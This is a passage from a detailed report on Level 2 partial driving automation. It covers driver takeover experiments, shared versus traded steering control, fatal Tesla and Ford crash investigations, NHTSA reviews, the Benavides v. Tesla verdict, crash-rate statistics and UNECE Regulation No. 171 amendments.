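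The figures also don't show that changing from automated to manual control made matters worse. All of these cars were closing in at the time, so the margin was bound to keep shrinking until the brakes took effect, even for someone who had been driving by hand throughout. Wang and Zhou have no such group for comparison. The data do show that a driver who has taken over may still be in danger for a couple of seconds, so the moment of takeover is a poor place to stop measuring.

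The more serious cases are closer to the test-track emergency. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and classed 323 as cases where the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 40% of those, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover, and in 17% the car braked at more than 5 m/s². In 97 cases, the vehicle ahead was visible on the video but was missing from the recorded signals, appeared in them late or didn't match them. Some of these may be silent failures on public roads, although the recordings don't show which component was at fault.

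Wang and Zhou found that drivers tend to take over when the car closes in faster than a person would allow, which also suggests why supervising drivers act late. They made this comparison using a formula for human braking, fitted to 822 takeovers, that estimates how a person would have slowed in the previous second. If drivers step in because the car hasn't slowed as they would have, they can't do so until after they would normally have started slowing.

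### Why takeover requests are a different problem

Much of the research on takeovers concerns Level 3 systems, which request the driver's help. Those results may not apply to Level 2, because the driver's task is different.

In one of Pipkorn's experiments, a hidden driver in the back seat made a Volvo behave like a Level 3 car, so the people in front didn't have to supervise it or watch the road. They received a takeover request before the car ahead moved aside and revealed the same kind of obstacle as in the supervised drives. None of them crashed, whereas more than a quarter of the supervising drivers had.

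This is because the drivers were asked to take over. They had been told that the car would stop driving, so by the time the obstacle appeared they had taken control and no longer expected the car to act. A supervising driver gets no such request and has to work out from the car's behaviour that it isn't responding. Pipkorn concludes that what is unsafe at one level of automation may be safe at the other.

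Takeover times measured after a request don't transfer to Level 2 driving either. Pipkorn cites earlier research in which they ranged from 0.7 to 23.8 seconds, and drivers generally took longer when they had more time. A slow response to a request with plenty of notice therefore doesn't show that a Level 2 driver would be equally slow in an emergency. Nor does a fast response show that a driver would react as quickly without a request, because timing starts when the message appears and may leave out the seconds a driver spends realising that something is wrong.

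The timing of the takeover request can also distort comparisons between Level 3 and manual driving. In some simulator studies, the request and the hazard appeared together, so drivers had to put their hands back on the wheel while the hazard approached, whereas manual drivers could act immediately. Pipkorn argues that some of the poor performance in those studies may reflect the time drivers needed to get ready. When the request came early enough, drivers handled the hazard much as they would have when driving manually.

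A request can itself cause problems because it gives drivers something to look at inside the car. Pipkorn found that drivers on public roads looked ahead less than manual drivers for up to 15 seconds after a request.

### What regulators call controllability

UNECE defines controllability as how likely it is that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. A Level 2 system's control actions must remain controllable for the driver, including when the system fails, reaches its limits or switches off. The design must account for the driver's potential reaction time, but UNECE gives no figure for it. Manufacturers tell the approval authority what approach they take, which might include limiting how strongly the system steers, adjusting the car's position in the lane or monitoring the driver.

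UNECE sets some numerical limits on steering. When a car is keeping to its lane, its sideways acceleration should normally stay within 3 m/s², and it may not increase faster than 5 m/s³ on average over half a second. A system that wrongly steered as hard as these limits allow would still move a car 0.8 metres to the lane line in about one second.

These rules help more when the car does the wrong thing than when it fails to act. Limiting the steering slows down a swerve and gives the driver longer to correct it, but it gives no extra time to a driver whose car hasn't detected an obstacle. To give that driver more time, the car would have to drive more slowly or leave a longer gap, so that the driver could see further ahead.

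The 50-newton limit on the force needed to override the steering also appears in UNECE's rules for emergency steering systems under Regulation No. 79. The *OICA-CLEPA bench study*, by the international associations of carmakers and their suppliers, supports this limit. All participants agreed that they could easily handle 50 newtons. A bench test can reasonably show whether people are strong enough, but it doesn't test someone taken by surprise with one relaxed hand on the wheel.

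Regulation No. 171 also allows the system to stay on while the driver makes minor corrections, such as steering round a pothole. Carmakers can choose whether to offer this, so a gentle push on the wheel adjusts the car's position in some cars and switches off the steering assistance in others.

### Sharing the wheel and trading it

In shared control, the driver and the system steer at the same time. Each applies a turning force to the steering wheel, and the wheel follows the sum of the two. The driver can feel which way the system is steering and can push against it. Researchers call this haptic shared control, because the information comes through touch. In traded control, only one of them steers at a time. When the driver pushes hard enough, the system stops steering, and it starts again when the driver stops pushing.

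Suppose the system pulls the wheel to the left with a turning force of 2 newton-metres, and the driver pushes to the right with 3. Under shared control, the wheel turns right with the remaining 1 newton-metre. Under traded control, the system stops steering and the driver's full 3 newton-metres turn the wheel. A driver who had been bracing against the system may then steer further than intended.

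Shared control could save time because the driver is already holding the wheel and feels a wrong turn as it begins. The driver also doesn't have to decide whether to take over, since a small push changes the car's path without ending the assistance. But the system keeps pushing too, even when it is wrong.

### A motorcyclist the system ignores

George and colleagues compared the two in a driving simulator in Delft. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers, wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel with force feedback. They drove along a winding two-way road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. Nine slower vehicles were going their way, so they had to keep pulling into the opposite lane to overtake, and five vehicles were coming towards them in that lane.

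Each person drove once by hand, four times with shared control and four times with traded control. On every automated drive, the system followed a recorded path that cut across a motorcyclist. It gave no warning, and the car and motorcyclist would collide unless the driver intervened. The motorcyclist's place in the traffic varied, and the drivers knew the system might not detect things correctly.

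Under traded control, the system stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton-metres of torque. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a push of about one newton at the rim, roughly a fiftieth of the force UNECE allows. The system resumed steering once the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

The table shows the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the results varied between drives.

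| | Shared compared with traded control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | 1.33 shorter | Yes |
| Lowest time to collision with the motorcyclist | 0.35 longer | Yes |
| Driver's greatest steering force | 0.57 lower | Yes |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 higher | Yes |
| Driver and system steering against each other | 0.10 higher | No |

With shared control, drivers responded sooner, needed less force and kept a somewhat larger margin. George and colleagues had also expected smoother driving and less conflict over the wheel, but found no evidence of either.

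The difference in reaction times is much larger than the difference in safety margin, and part of it may come from how drivers held the wheel. Under shared control, a reaction began when the driver's force opposed the system's. A driver with a firm grip resists as soon as the wheel turns the wrong way, perhaps before understanding why. Under traded control, a firm grip switches the system off, so drivers who want its help have to hold the wheel loosely. Quick resistance helps the motorcyclist, but it doesn't show that the driver noticed the danger sooner.

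Drivers also reported having more control, understanding the car better and working together with it more under shared control. These comparisons were exploratory, meaning that George and colleagues hadn't predicted them. Feeling in control was a poor guide to reaction speed, since drivers tended to report more control after drives on which they had reacted more slowly. They felt responsible in both modes, which suggests that instructions can make drivers accept responsibility without improving their ability to intervene.

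The experiment leaves open whether shared control would prevent complacency. The system failed on every automated drive, about every 105 seconds, so drivers had little chance to start trusting it. George and colleagues also deliberately built simple versions of both modes, without the audible warnings a commercial system might use.

A motorcyclist in the path of a turning car is also a favourable case for shared control, because the driver feels the system's mistake through the wheel. With a stationary obstacle straight ahead, the system keeps to its lane and the wheel feels normal. If the driver tries to swerve, a shared system may pull back towards the middle of the lane, whereas a traded system stops steering.

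### Owners who can nudge the wheel

In some cars already on sale, the automated steering stays on when the driver makes small corrections, a feature known as cooperative steering. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used systems with or without this feature. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on when the driver moved the car within its lane, while General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot stopped steering.

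The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat with the system on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup truck whose trailer was touching the lane line. In a third, the trailer had been weaving in and out of its lane. IIHS asked the owners whether they would steer to one side and whether they would put a hand on the wheel.

| | Clear road | Trailer on the line | Weaving trailer |
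|---|---|---|---|
| Owners with cooperative steering would steer to one side | 36% more likely | 26% more likely | 29% more likely |
| Owners with cooperative steering would keep their hands off the wheel | Similar | 40% less likely | 48% less likely |

These are relative differences. If 50 in 100 General Motors and Tesla owners would have kept their hands off the wheel beside the steady trailer, a 40% reduction would mean that 30 in 100 Ford and Nissan owners would have done so.

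Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that drivers may hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time. Tesla drivers had to switch Autopilot back on after steering. Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane and stopped steering, and sometimes after a delay. If Mueller is right, the annoyance affects safety, because drivers will put off corrections that interrupt the system's help, whereas people driving by hand have no such reason to delay moving over.

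The survey relied on what owners said they would do, without observing their driving. It also compared customers of two pairs of carmakers, and these customers may differ in other ways, such as how much they trust their cars. But the rule about hands doesn't easily explain the result, because each pair includes one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. One group also wasn't simply more inclined to hold the wheel everywhere, since owners gave similar answers about their hands on a clear road.

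Most owners believed that their system kept helping when they steered, whether or not it did. They are therefore less likely to have deliberately calculated whether they would need to reactivate it, though they could have picked up the habit without thinking about how the system worked.

### What shared steering costs

The belief is also a hazard in cars where the driver and the system trade control. A Tesla owner might edge away from a lorry, relax their grip and assume that Autopilot is still steering. But their steering has switched it off, so nobody is keeping the car in its lane until they notice the change on the display. Cooperative steering avoids this after small corrections because the system stays on.

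Conflict over the wheel is the main drawback of continuous shared control. Drivers in Delft complained of forces that worked against their intentions, and one felt less responsible after the system had forced them into certain moves. Others disliked the abrupt changes under traded control. The more driver and system pushed against each other, the less likely drivers were to feel that the car had understood them. The experimental system did not adapt to individual drivers, so this feeling depended on how well its fixed settings suited them. Weaker forces would reduce the conflict but also give less help on a bend and less information through the wheel.

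Shared control of the kind George and colleagues tested also works only while the driver holds the wheel. Drivers would lose the convenience of hands-free driving and have to hold the wheel for hours on a long motorway trip. Some might welcome that as relief from boredom, but others would probably switch the system off or look for ways to fool it.

With cooperative steering, a carmaker can make it easy for drivers to intervene without the burden of a constant grip. Ford's system, for example, accepts small corrections and still allows hands-free driving on approved roads. The benefit is greatest when a small movement within the lane is enough, such as when a trailer drifts alongside. To get round an obstacle in the middle of the lane, the driver has to steer much further and needs a system that yields immediately to the driver's steering.

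## Crash investigations, court cases and crash rates

Experiments can only simulate the emergencies in which supervision matters most. Investigators of real crashes have repeatedly found drivers who did not respond to a hazard that had been in view for several seconds, often while passing the car's attention check. Crash statistics don't yet show whether partial automation makes driving safer overall, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways and people use the systems mostly on safer roads.

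### Five fatal crashes

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated fatal crashes of Level 2 cars since 2016. For five of these crashes, the table shows what is known about the driver's hands and eyes and the warnings.

| Crash | Hands | Eyes | Warnings to the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 (Tesla Model S) | On the wheel for 25 seconds in 37 minutes | Not monitored | Seven hands-on requests during the trip |
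| Mountain View, California, March 2018 (Tesla Model X) | Not detected in the last 6 seconds | Not monitored | Hands-on requests, the last more than 15 minutes earlier |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 (Tesla Model 3) | Not detected in nearly the last 8 seconds | Not monitored | None |
| San Antonio, Texas, February 2024 (Ford Mustang Mach-E) | Not monitored in hands-free mode | On the road for at most 1 of the last 5 seconds | Eyes-on requests 29 and 8 seconds before impact |
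| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 2024 (Ford Mustang Mach-E) | Not monitored in hands-free mode | Classed as on the road for all of the last 5 seconds | Eyes-on request 26 seconds before impact |

In the Williston crash, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing its path. Six of the seven requests for the driver to put his hands on the wheel came with a sound, according to CleanTechnica (2017). NHTSA found that the driver's last recorded action, less than two minutes before the impact, was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph (119 km/h). The lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for relying too much on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting the Tesla driver disengage from driving for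 so long.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes a crash in Mountain View in which the car steered itself out of its lane, accelerated towards the end of a concrete barrier and hit it at about 71 mph. The driver had been playing a game on his phone. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 34 seconds of the last minute, but not during the final six seconds. A hand on the wheel might have helped in this kind of emergency, but he had let go at about the time the car began to veer.

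In the Delray Beach crash, as in Williston, a Tesla drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the road. But the driver had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds earlier, so a gradual loss of vigilance can't explain why he didn't react. A typical hands-on rule couldn't have helped him much either. Under the original text of Regulation No. 171, the first request could have come five seconds after he let go, less than three seconds before the impact.

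After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to find a better way to judge driver engagement than measuring force on the steering wheel. After the Mountain View crash, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. SAE never replied, and NHTSA had still not produced a standard when the NTSB reported on the two Ford crashes in March 2026.

### Distracted drivers whom the camera rated attentive

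Unlike the earlier Teslas, the Fords had a camera that tracked the driver's eyes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that both drivers still hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph without braking or steering.

In San Antonio, the Ford driver was following directions to a charging station at night. A Honda had stopped in the middle lane of the motorway, and its driver's blood alcohol level was about four times the legal limit. A woman driving ahead of the Ford changed lanes to avoid the Honda, and estimated that the crash happened 5 to 15 seconds later. The Ford driver therefore probably had several seconds to see the Honda.

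In his last five seconds he looked at the centre screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. Another passage in the same report says he looked at the road for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. At 74.7 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 80 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.4 seconds without braking. Only the first glance at the road came early enough for him to stop, and when it ended he had 0.8 seconds left to start braking.

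Ford's software prompted drivers to watch the road after they had looked away for five continuous seconds, but a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer. The software therefore rated this driver attentive, with medium to high confidence, until impact. The NTSB estimated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash.

Euro NCAP's criteria for driver monitoring would have classed the Ford driver as distracted. They require a car to detect when a driver has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. An extra warning might have saved the Honda's driver, but the Ford driver had already received two in the half-minute before the crash, and each time he looked up and then went back to the screen.

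The Philadelphia driver probably got past the camera in a different way. She had drunk alcohol and used cannabis, and was driving at about 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Two seconds before the crash, the camera photographed her facing forward with both eyes open, holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put a volunteer in the same position with a phone, and whenever he looked at it, the software recorded that he was looking through the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that the driver could have used a phone this way without getting a warning, and probably did.

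Ford had also designed the cruise control in both cars so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow down for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving, because false alarms could make the car brake for a bridge or a road sign. In the owner's manual, Ford warned that the system was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention this limit, so owners could hardly have known about it. Automatic emergency braking, a separate function, was switched on in both cars but didn't intervene. Ford told the NTSB that it would not have expected current systems to recognise a stationary car reliably at night and at that speed.

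According to KVIA, a Ford spokesperson responded that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That fits SAE International's narrow definition of a failure, but it is hard to argue that drivers understood when they had to act if the manual left out one of the main cases. The omission doesn't excuse someone who was looking at a screen or a phone, since the manual did tell drivers to keep their eyes on the road.

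The NTSB asked Ford to make its monitoring add up short distractions and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new Level 2 car. It also wanted Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and to restrict speeding. In the Philadelphia crash, the car's emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph.

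### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Investigators can study only a handful of crashes in this much detail, too few to show whether the drivers were typical. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside. The agency's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on.

NHTSA set aside 377 of these crashes because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, or Autopilot was not fully on or had nothing to do with the crash. The largest remaining group was 211 crashes in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of them killed a total of 14 people.

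For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA also checked the drivers' reactions in 135 crashes. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

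These drivers had met Autopilot's criteria for engagement. NHTSA had noticed the same thing at an earlier stage, when Fortune (2022) reported that many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still took no action. In the crashes with emergency vehicles that were captured on video, the hazard should have been visible for eight seconds on average. These crashes involved ordinary owners on public roads, and they match the results of the Swedish test-track experiments, where drivers with their hands on the wheel also drove into an obstacle.

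In another 111 crashes, which are relevant to the problem of traded control, the driver seems to have turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering without realising it, while the car kept up its speed. NHTSA analysed 55 of these crashes in detail and found that 43 happened less than five seconds after the automatic steering switched off. Other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested resumed automatically after the driver steered. Like Alexandra Mueller of IIHS, NHTSA was concerned that Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from getting involved.

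NHTSA had no comparison group of people driving manually, who also hit things they should have seen. Its analysts already knew where the danger was when they judged what an attentive driver would have noticed. The figures are strong evidence that many Autopilot drivers failed to supervise the car when they had time to react, but they can't show how much more often these drivers missed visible hazards than manual drivers did.

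### A recall and an inquiry into the recall

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled all of its roughly two million American cars with Autopilot. A software update made the visual warnings more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show that they were paying attention would temporarily lose the feature, according to Teslarati.

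NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, having linked foreseeable misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes. On the same day it opened an inquiry, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked, because it had learnt of further crashes in cars with the update. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that the agency was also concerned that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. The drivers who most need such a safeguard are the least likely to opt in or leave it on. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026.

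Two newer investigations concern Full Self-Driving. One began in October 2024, after a Tesla using the system killed a pedestrian in poor visibility. Tesla's software is supposed to detect when fog, glare or dust degrades the cameras' view and warn the driver. CarComplaints.com's *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* (2026) describes evidence that it sometimes did so too late or not at all, and that some cars lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. That stage typically comes before a possible recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

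The other, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. By December, NHTSA was examining 62 complaints, and the investigation covered 2.9 million cars. Many of the drivers in these crashes said the car had given no warning before behaving erratically, according to Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. A driver who waits to see whether the car will stop for a red light may have only a second or two left to brake. The investigation still seemed to be under way in October 2026, when La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) listed it among Tesla's unresolved problems.

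*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three fatal crashes in the United States in which Tesla reported that one of the two systems was on. The federal records are partly redacted, which limits what the public can learn about the causes.

### A jury divides the blame

Courts decide who is legally responsible for a particular death, separately from whether regulators find a system defective. Prosecutors charged the Philadelphia driver with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case had no trial date in March 2026, according to Newsday. In Miami, a federal jury had already found that a carmaker shared the blame with an inattentive driver.

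The case, Benavides v. Tesla, arose from a crash in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot from braking. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

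In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect. The plaintiffs say that Tesla misled McGee about how safe Autopilot was and that defects in the car contributed, as Curley reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Both accounts can be partly true. McGee chose to reach for the phone, so he was responsible for not watching. But Tesla decided how the car would respond when a driver stopped watching, and which roads he could use Autopilot on.

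McGee's car responded to the accelerator even though he wasn't looking at the road. In another fatal crash, in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator to the floor before the car hit a house, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. Whether such cases count as Autopilot crashes or manual ones depends partly on how those terms are defined.

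The appeal has drawn in others with a stake in who pays:

- The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court in July 2026 to cancel the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory ones, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). If the court counted only Tesla's share, the limit would be about $129 million.
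- A manufacturers' association argued in August that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang reports in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (2026).
- An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied in September that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

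On 9 November 2026, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, according to Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026).

If the verdict stands, it will be an exception to Elish's moral crumple zone, because the jury did not put all the blame on the nearest human. Jurors heard weeks of evidence about the car's design and marketing, which the people who judged Robyn in the online experiment did not have. The jury still assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as the company.

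### Do cars with partial automation crash less?

A system could cause some deaths and still prevent more, so individual crashes can't settle whether partial automation is safe. Researchers at IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, have looked for an overall benefit in crash records and insurance claims.

The NTSB summarises one of these studies, by Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2024). She compared 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013 to 2017 BMWs equipped with Level 2 systems to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After she adjusted for other differences, including headlight quality, the Level 2 cars did not crash less. IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience, not a safety feature. The Highway Loss Data Institute's 2024 work on insurance claims also gave no convincing evidence of an extra benefit.

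This kind of study compares cars that have the system with cars that don't, whether or not the driver was using it at the time. That avoids a serious bias but also dilutes any effect. If drivers use Level 2 on trips that would otherwise account for 10% of their crashes, and the system prevents a third of those crashes, their total falls by only 3.3%, which a study could easily miss. An increase of a third on the same trips would be just as hard to detect. The cars in Cicchino's study are also old, and their systems did less than current ones.

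Tesla publishes much more favourable figures. For the third quarter of 2024, it reported one crash for every 7.08 million miles driven with Autopilot and one for every 1.29 million miles driven in Teslas without it. If these figures are taken at face value, Autopilot made driving more than five times as safe.

### How road type distorts the comparison

People use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile whether or not it is on. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is one crash for every 4 million miles on motorways and one for every million miles on other roads, and that automation changes neither rate. Drivers cover 100 million miles with Autopilot on and 100 million with it off.

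| | System on | Driving by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway miles | 90 million | 20 million |
| Miles on other roads | 10 million | 80 million |
| Crashes on motorways | 22.5 | 5 |
| Crashes on other roads | 10 | 80 |
| All crashes | 32.5 | 85 |
| Miles per crash | 3.1 million | 1.2 million |

The system appears to make driving 2.6 times as safe, although it has no effect. If it increased crashes by 20% on both kinds of road, there would be 39 crashes with the system on, and it would still look more than twice as safe.

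With these crash rates, road type alone could produce at most a fourfold difference, so it wouldn't fully explain Tesla's figures. But drivers also switch the system off in bad weather and roadworks, and those who use it may differ from those who don't. Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted earlier Tesla figures for road type and drivers' ages in a study first released in 2021, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared.

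### Crashes that carmakers never hear about

A crash rate also depends on which crashes the carmaker counts. Tesla's figures mostly cover crashes that set off an airbag or another explosive safety device, such as a seat-belt tensioner. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that American police record. If two groups of cars were equally safe, counting only airbag crashes in one and all police-recorded crashes in the other would make the first look 5.6 times as safe. Tesla can also miss severe crashes if the car has no mobile signal or the impact damages its antenna. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that had not reached Tesla through its data link.

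Since July 2021, companies have had to tell NHTSA about serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of impact. By the end of 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. These counts are a poor guide to how dangerous each company's cars are, because other carmakers probably miss more of their crashes than Tesla does. Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, whereas Ford learnt of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post by the driver on an owners' forum. It learnt of the Philadelphia crash a month afterwards, when the NTSB contacted the company.

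To calculate crash rates from these reports, researchers would also need to know how far people drive with each system on. The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make carmakers report that mileage. NHTSA never did, and in 2026 the NTSB gave up on the recommendation and recorded NHTSA's response as unacceptable.

Even a crash that the carmaker knows about may leave little evidence. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved the BlueCruise data and pictures of the road recorded nothing. In Philadelphia, the module saved only the last two seconds before the crash. American rules don't require carmakers to record whether a Level 2 system was on, and the police and the NTSB could not have found out without Ford's help. In 2025, NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a requirement. The European Union already requires new cars to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

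### The failures that drivers caught

Better crash records would still leave out the times when supervision worked. If a car fails to detect a stopped lorry and the driver brakes in time, there is no crash to investigate. Inattentive drivers therefore make up a far larger share of the drivers in crash files than of the drivers on the road.

Suppose cars miss 1,000 hazards, and their drivers are inattentive for 100 of them. If inattentive drivers crash half the time and attentive ones 1% of the time, there would be 50 crashes with inattentive drivers and 9 with attentive ones. Drivers would have avoided a crash in the other 941 cases. But an investigator who read only the 59 crash files would find an inattentive driver in 85% of them and might conclude that people can't supervise these cars.

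The numbers are invented, and the true rate of rescue could be much higher or lower. NHTSA measured how often drivers who crashed had failed to react, but judging supervision requires knowing what share of all missed hazards end in a crash. The files also omit drivers who stop watching but don't crash, including most of those passers-by have filmed asleep in moving Teslas.

A falling crash rate would be ambiguous for the same reason. If a software update halved the number of hazards that a car missed, and drivers responded by catching 90% of the rest instead of 95%, the number of crashes would stay the same. If the update cut missed hazards by slightly more than half, crashes would fall even though drivers had become worse supervisors. Carmakers' reports to NHTSA can't be used to separate the two effects, because they cover only crashes.

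## How regulators choose between hands-on and hands-free driving

Regulators can't yet tell from crash statistics whether hands-free driving is safe, so they have had to choose on other grounds. UNECE began by requiring hands on the wheel and has since voted twice to loosen that rule. In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, went further and approved Tesla's system for hands-free use in towns as well as on motorways. The US federal government leaves the choice to carmakers.

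### Two rounds of amendments to Regulation No. 171

The original text of UNECE Regulation No. 171 took effect on 22 September 2024 and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel on every road. The first set of changes, the 01 series of amendments, followed a year later. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes provisions for systems that start manoeuvres themselves and for systems that do not ask drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. No country applying the regulation objected within six months, so the changes became binding on 26 September 2025, according to a United Nations notice (2025).

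From then on, a carmaker could get approval for a system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways while a camera checked their eyes. The car could also change lanes there without the driver requesting it, but only while the driver's hands were on the wheel.

On motorways, the 02 series removes that restriction. The car may overtake without the driver's confirmation and with the driver's hands off the wheel, according to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026) by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels. On other roads, including city streets, the car may also start manoeuvres by itself, but the driver must hold the wheel.

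UNECE's working party on automated vehicles endorsed the 02 series in January 2026. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) listed it among the proposals on which the EU had to take a position before the June vote. The countries that apply UNECE's rules adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

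The 02 series is not yet in force. After a vote, UNECE notifies the countries concerned, and the change takes effect unless enough of them object within six months (European Commission, 2025). The earliest possible date is therefore late December 2026. January 2027 is more likely, because The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives that month as the expected start for rules adopted at the same round of meetings.

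UNECE has also been considering whether to widen the 2025 version. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) would let cars omit the hands-on request on "highway-like" roads at up to 130 km/h. According to an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs, such a road would need at least two lanes, a speed limit of at least 80 km/h and a physical barrier between the two directions. It could have no junctions, railway crossings or pedestrian crossings at road level. These conditions exclude most of the hazards that require quick steering corrections in town. The working party sent the proposal forward for a vote in November 2026.

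### What Norway and China asked

Participants at the January 2026 session disagreed about what the amendments were for. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had evaluated them before changing them again. Norway's representative asked something similar. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, the chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems in the previous one.

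That answers the suggestion that the earlier rules were defective, but not the request for evidence. The 2025 version had been in force for four months, which was hardly long enough to collect any. The chair of the working party said the regulation was expected to improve safety and that data from any delegation would be welcome. The working party then adopted the draft at the same session.

Norway's representative also expressed concern that more hands-free driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres could bring these systems too close to automated driving, but welcomed the improvements to driver monitoring.

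The distinction matters because UNECE now has separate rules for cars that drive themselves. The Straits Times reports that these rules require rigorous testing, audited safety management, continuous monitoring and data recording. A carmaker that sells a similar-looking system under Regulation No. 171 can rely on the driver to catch what the car misses. Norway worries that if the driver has little left to do, the car is being used like a self-driving one without having to meet the same standard.

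In May, the Norwegian expert asked what safety benefit the "highway-like" category would have. The Chinese expert objected that the category did not fit China's road classification, and the French expert said it was meant only for the 02 series.

### The argument over letting go

ETSC objects to the 02 series because drivers pay less attention as systems become more capable, and because they remain fully responsible in law for whatever the car does. It also argues that a camera can confirm that drivers are looking at the road but not that they are thinking about it.

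The first objection goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the field studies disagree about how much attention drops and few of them separate the effect of automation from the effect of easier roads. The third objection is hard to dispute, but the Swedish experiments showed that it also applies to hands-on driving.

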